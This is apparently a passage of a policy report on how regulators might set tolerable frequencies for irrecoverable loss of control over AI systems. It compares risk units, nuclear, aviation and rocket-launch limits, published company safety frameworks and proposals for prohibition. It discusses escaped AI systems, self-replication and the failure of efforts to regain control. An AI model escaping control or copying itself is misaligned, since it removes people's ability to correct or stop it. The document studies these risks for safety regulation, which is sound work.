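People may lose something important even if an uncontrollable system never hurts anyone. Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people, incapacitation means that people can no longer build flourishing lives, and disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences how civilisation develops. On one account, domination requires only the ability to control people, not its use, so a kind superintelligence that nobody could stop might still dominate humanity. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* accepts that people would lose their agency under such a system, but considers this far better than losing control of a hostile one.

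Most escaped AI systems wouldn't disempower people. An idle copy on a hidden server, for example, doesn't dominate anyone. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI.

It also matters whether people chose to give up control. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right if people choose it knowingly, but objects to having it forced on them. Someone optimistic about what AI systems would do with the future might accept that disempowerment is likely and still deny that it would be a catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore treats the likelihood of disempowerment and its badness as separate claims.

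The size condition would count even a kind superintelligence that nobody could stop, because h measures the harm a system could do, not the harm it is likely to do. People couldn't be sure in advance that the system was kind, and they couldn't correct it if its aims later changed. These are reasons to count it, even though someone concerned only with deaths might call it a false alarm.

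## In what unit should it be counted, and how often could it be tolerated?

Once a regulator has decided which losses of control to count, it has to set a limit on how often they can be tolerated. How strict that limit is depends heavily on the unit. A limit of one in 100,000 is strict if it covers the whole AI industry for a decade, but far too loose if it applies to every hour that every copy of a model runs.

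### Converting between units

The examples so far have mostly used the developer-year. In a hypothetical case, ten developers each have to stay below 10⁻⁵ irrecoverable losses per developer-year. Each has five models in use and completes four large training runs and 20 deployments a year. If all models, runs and deployments are equally risky, the same limit can take any of these forms.

| Unit | Calculation | Equivalent limit |
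|---|---|---|
| One developer for a year | | 10⁻⁵ |
| One model in use for a year | 10⁻⁵ ÷ 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One training run | 10⁻⁵ ÷ 4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One deployment | 10⁻⁵ ÷ 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The whole industry for a year | 10⁻⁵ × 10 | 10⁻⁴ |
| The whole industry for a decade | 1 − e^(−0.001) | About 0.1% |

The rows stop being equivalent when a developer changes how it operates. If it doubles the number of models it runs, a limit per developer-year requires each model to become twice as safe, while a limit per model-year lets the developer take twice the risk. A limit per training run covers escapes before deployment but doesn't account for how long people use the model. A limit per deployment gives a developer a reason to bundle 20 uses into one release. A company can also double its allowance under a developer-year limit by splitting in two.

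Running time is probably the worst unit. In American aviation, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one event in 114,155 plane-years, which is close to 10⁻⁵ a year for a plane that flies continuously. But a developer might run a million instances all year, or 8.76 billion instance-hours. At one loss per billion hours, it would lose control irrecoverably about nine times a year. Instances of the same model also share the same flaws, so their risks are not independent.

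The public's main interest is in the industry's total risk, however many companies there are. A regulator could cap that total at, say, 10⁻⁴ a year and divide it equally among developers. With 20 developers instead of ten, each would be allowed 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year instead of 10⁻⁵.

### A single probability

The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate the overall probability that an extremely powerful AI system escapes human control, which he calls the Compton constant. The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. Some of the project's scientists worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Compton decided to leave if the chance was above three in a million, according to MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer's personal essay.

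Compton's limit was for the death of everyone, whereas Tegmark's constant is for loss of control, so comparing them requires an estimate of the chance that loss of control would kill everyone. If that chance is 10%, Compton's limit of three in a million would allow a 3 × 10⁻⁵ chance of losing control. Spread over ten developers and ten years, that is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per developer-year, about 33 times stricter than 10⁻⁵.

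The engineer compares Compton's limit with a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The lower figure is about four orders of magnitude above three in a million but, as the engineer acknowledges, it covers a whole field, not one project for one year. If the 5% referred to ten developers over ten years, the same risk would be about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per developer-year, a much smaller number.

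A single probability is useful for deciding whether to build such systems at all. It is less useful for supervising companies, because it doesn't show which of them is taking too much risk, or when.

### Why a yearly rate fits badly

A yearly rate suits reactors better than AI systems because a plant changes little from one year to the next, while AI developers replace their systems every few months. After an accident at one plant, hundreds of others also keep running, and their operators can learn from it. A single irrecoverable loss of control over an AI system could leave no chance to apply its lessons.

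Suppose a developer introduces a new model each quarter and the chance of an irrecoverable loss of control triples each time, from 1 in a million to 3, 9 and then 27. The year's total is 40 in a million, and about two-thirds of it comes from the last quarter. If the trend continues, the following year's total is 3,240 in a million, or about 0.3%. A regulator who relied on the previous year's rate would underestimate the risk by a factor of 81.

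An average number of losses also makes little sense if the first one could end the series. At the invented event tree's rate of 0.0033 per developer-year, ten developers would average 1.65 irrecoverable losses in 50 years. If nobody is in a position to suffer a second, the useful figure is the chance of at least one:

1 − e^(−1.65) = 81%.

For rare events, the average number of losses is close to the chance of at least one loss. Over a single year, the average is 0.033 and the chance is 3.2%.

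A better approach is to estimate the probability for a stated period ahead and revise it before each risky decision. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends something similar for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. The project would pause at checkpoints before and after the main stage of training, before using a model internally, and before giving it new permissions. At each checkpoint, a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree to continue.

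A yearly limit could then work as a budget. If a developer is allowed a risk of 10⁻⁵ for the year and estimates that training its next model carries a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁶, it has 6 × 10⁻⁶ left for everything it does with the model afterwards.

### Deriving a limit from tolerable harm

The division that links the American limit on large early releases to a tolerable risk of death also works for AI. Suppose society would tolerate ultimate harm at a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per developer-year, and that an irrecoverable loss has a 0.1 chance of leading to it. The limit on irrecoverable losses is then

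10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ per developer-year.

Both inputs are illustrative. No authority has set the 10⁻⁶, and there is no well-studied case to take the 0.1 from. An error in either changes the limit in proportion.

| Chance of ultimate harm, given irrecoverable loss | Limit per developer-year | How far the invented event tree (0.0033) exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | About 100-fold |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 330-fold |
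| 0.3 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | About 1,000-fold |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 3,300-fold |

The last column illustrates how demanding such a limit would be, though it is not evidence about real developers. Even if the hypothetical developer never deployed a misaligned system, thefts, malfunctions and the other routes would add up to 0.001 a year, 100 times the limit of 10⁻⁵.

The nuclear regulators used a worst-case chance of death to be safe, and this was practical because that chance was only 3%. The worst-case chance for AI is close to 100%, so the same caution would produce the strictest row of the table, even though most escaped systems might be too weak to do much harm.

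Separate limits for different kinds of system would help. In the previous section's invented figures, a loss leads to ultimate harm with probability 0.005 if the system is as good as a team of experts, and 0.8 if it is a superintelligence. Giving each class the full 10⁻⁶ would double the total risk, so the regulator would have to divide it. The American rules for rocket launches show the principle. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain that launch companies once had to keep the risk from debris, toxic release and blast below 30 × 10⁻⁶ each, and that a single limit of 10⁻⁴ for all three together later replaced these. Splitting the tolerable harm equally between the two classes of AI system gives

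- expert-level systems: 5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.005 = 10⁻⁴ losses per developer-year
- superintelligences: 5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.8 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷ losses per developer-year.

Koessler and colleagues point out that the likelihood of an intermediate event is usually easier to estimate than that of the harm itself, but that it is even harder to decide what likelihood to accept. People have views about how often a technology can be allowed to kill someone, but few have a view about how often an AI system can be allowed to permanently escape human control.

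### What other industries tolerate

The limits below come from Koessler and colleagues for aviation and nuclear power, and from the MIRI essay for the rest.

| Activity | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | "Unacceptable" above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year, "broadly acceptable" below 10⁻⁶ |
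| NASA crewed flight | Death of the crew | 1 in 270 per mission |
| A well-run US refinery | One death from a single source of risk | Roughly 10⁻⁴ a year |
| First atomic bombs | Death of everyone | 3 × 10⁻⁶ in total (Compton's personal limit) |

NASA's limit is by far the loosest, but astronauts know the danger and volunteer for it. Most people at risk from an AI system would neither know the danger nor have volunteered for it, so the nuclear limits are a closer match.

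Many regulators treat a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as acceptable for an individual. By that standard, the 10⁻⁶ in the derivation is too high. If ultimate harm killed everyone, ten developers would together expose each person on Earth to a risk of 10⁻⁵ a year, ten times the level those regulators accept. In a population of eight billion, that is an expected 80,000 deaths a year. Bringing each person's risk down to 10⁻⁶ would require lowering the limit on irrecoverable losses to 10⁻⁶ per developer-year.

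Limits on individual risk also don't account for how many people die at once, so some regulators set stricter limits for large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency is 10⁻⁶ a year under British rules on transporting dangerous substances, but 10⁻¹¹ under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. Since the limits in two rich countries can differ by a factor of 100,000 for the same number of deaths, precedent can't settle how often to tolerate an event that could kill billions.

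Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had copied their limits from other industries or countries. Few had done a cost-benefit analysis. The shipping industry did one, using company revenue to measure benefit. It calculated aviation's revenue per death and applied that ratio to ships. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of benefits such as scientific breakthroughs. A regulator who allowed more risk in return for such benefits would have to defend that judgement openly.

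An AI regulator could set a limit despite this disagreement by using two figures, as British nuclear regulation does. Risks above the higher figure are "unacceptable", and those below the lower one are "broadly acceptable". Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. For AI, the figures could be, for example, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ irrecoverable losses of control per developer-year. The regulator would then need only a rough estimate of each developer's risk.

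### Proposals for AI

Nobody appears to have proposed a specific tolerable frequency for irrecoverable loss of control. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest to ranking it against other risks, suggesting without numbers that the government project "might have a lower tolerance" for it than for concentration of power. That ranking is reasonable if people could later take power back from a small group, but a group with a powerful and obedient AI system might be as hard to remove as an uncontrolled AI.

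*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) offers a template with the numbers left blank. One example is AI that speeds up machine-learning research by y%, with a corresponding "z% increase in the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios". Whoever fills in the template should state z in percentage points, because a 50% increase adds five in a million to a baseline probability of 10⁻⁵ but 1,650 in a million to a baseline of 0.0033.

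Raman and colleagues also treat self-replication as a possible red line and want the threshold set several levels below it to leave a margin of safety. Models already pass many self-replication tests, so little of that margin may remain.

The proposal from Campos and colleagues fits an intermediate metric best. Most of the group works at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risk. Ideally, they would express the tolerable risk as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would describe a scenario in words and put a number only on its probability, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. Irrecoverable loss of control could be one such scenario.

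They would then translate the limit into things a developer can measure. If a model passes a certain score on a test of a dangerous capability, the developer's safeguards have to reach a matching standard. For example, once a model can copy itself to outside machines, the developer might have to show in drills that it can stop such copying 99.9% of the time. Choosing any two of the tolerable risk, the capability score and the safeguard standard determines the third.

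In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 AI developers and found that none stated a tolerable risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely such harm could be before the company would stop. xAI gave figures for misuse, 100 deaths or $1 billion, but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind explicitly attached no criteria for acceptable risk to its misalignment thresholds, which it called exploratory. Companies revise these policies, so the findings describe 2025 and may not apply to the versions now in force.

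Some policies also measured risk relative to what competitors did. Anthropic's policy allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor had already built an equally dangerous system without such safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. A limit per developer-year would rule out this reasoning, since each company would have to meet it whatever the others did.

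The law gives companies little reason to be more precise. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its severity, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, without setting a tolerable frequency. It also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own published policy, so a company takes on more legal risk by committing to a number than by making a vague promise.

### Does a bad number beat no number?

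SaferAI argues that even poor estimates are worth making because they force people to write down their assumptions, which others can dispute. The history of nuclear power supports this. In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large study to estimate reactor accidents with event trees. Critics attacked its figures, and in 1979 the NRC withdrew part of its support. Yet the study had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on. The Three Mile Island accident, later in 1979, fitted this finding.

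Critics reply that the reactor engineers could work from known parts and failure records. For loss of control, most of the uncertainty is about which events to include and how they affect one another. Experts might agree on every narrow question and still disagree completely about the total. The calculation would then mostly reflect the choices of whoever drew the diagram, and it might be better to ask the experts for the total directly.

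SaferAI argues that people find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question lets each expert imagine a different scenario. It has used this approach for AI-assisted cyberattacks. But it is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control, which it concedes is very different from the nuclear case.

After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Several of them work at SaferAI or developed methods that the paper discusses, so they are not outside critics. They accept that reactor-style methods fit general-purpose AI poorly and warn about dependence between inputs. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be linked, and one with ten inputs has 45, but most current models assume no links. The invented event tree has six inputs and therefore 15 pairs.

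Even so, Jackson and colleagues think building a model is useful before anyone trusts its result, because it shows which evidence is missing and which steps affect the outcome most. The invented event tree was useful in this way, although its total is worthless as a forecast.

The case against enforcing a number is stronger. A limit gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, which is easy when the inputs are this uncertain. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors estimate each step so that no single assessor determines the total. For now, they would use a numerical limit to inform decisions, not dictate them. Companies would use it to help choose which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards, and would mostly rely on tests for those capabilities. That is a sensible use for a limit of 10⁻⁵, because a developer cannot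 show that it meets the limit by pointing to a lack of past incidents.

### Who decides, and the case for prohibition

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies and safety organisations are setting numbers that the public should decide. They say these groups have taken over that decision and used talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks to justify weaker standards than other dangerous technologies have to meet. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who held that in a democracy experts should only estimate the risk, and elected institutions should then decide how much to accept.

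Their paper is mainly about military AI, and they would probably reject a metric for loss of control because they think safety can be assessed only for a specific use. The break-in at Hugging Face makes it harder to dismiss escapes as speculation, but their point about who should decide still holds. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds, and Campos and colleagues would also have regulators set them.

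In older technologies, engineers rate safety systems by how often they fail when needed. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a standard scale on which the lowest of four levels allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases. The hypothetical developer, whose attempts to regain control fail 23% of the time, wouldn't reach even that level.

Some people would rather prohibit the most dangerous systems than set a tolerable rate for losing control of them. Jackson and colleagues point to the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines instead of managing their risks. Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks absolute, so that no benefit could justify accepting them. The former ExxonMobil engineer argues that a mature industry facing even a small chance of killing everyone would stop work at once, and favours an international agreement not to build superintelligence until people know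 how to do so safely.

A ban avoids much of the dispute over estimates and is easier to explain than a limit of 10⁻⁵. But it can only forbid actions, such as training a superintelligence, not accidents. Choosing which actions to ban still takes a rough judgement of how dangerous each one is, and some risk remains because someone might break the ban. The engineer guesses that a ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk of extinction by a factor of 10 to 100, and that heavy investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of 10. Together, these would reduce a 5% risk to 5 × 10⁻⁵ at best, about 17 times Compton's limit.

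Regulators can also combine prohibitions with numerical limits. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that risk management in all five fields they studied (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) combines firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the remaining risk. They caution that developers can't yet give such guarantees about how an AI model will behave, because nobody designs its inner workings by hand. Guarantees about its surroundings are more practical. A regulator could require that people always be able to cut a data centre's power and network connections by means that no AI system can interfere with, and forbid developers from running their most capable models outside such data centres. The numerical limit would then apply to events these rules can't prevent, such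 as theft of a model's weights.
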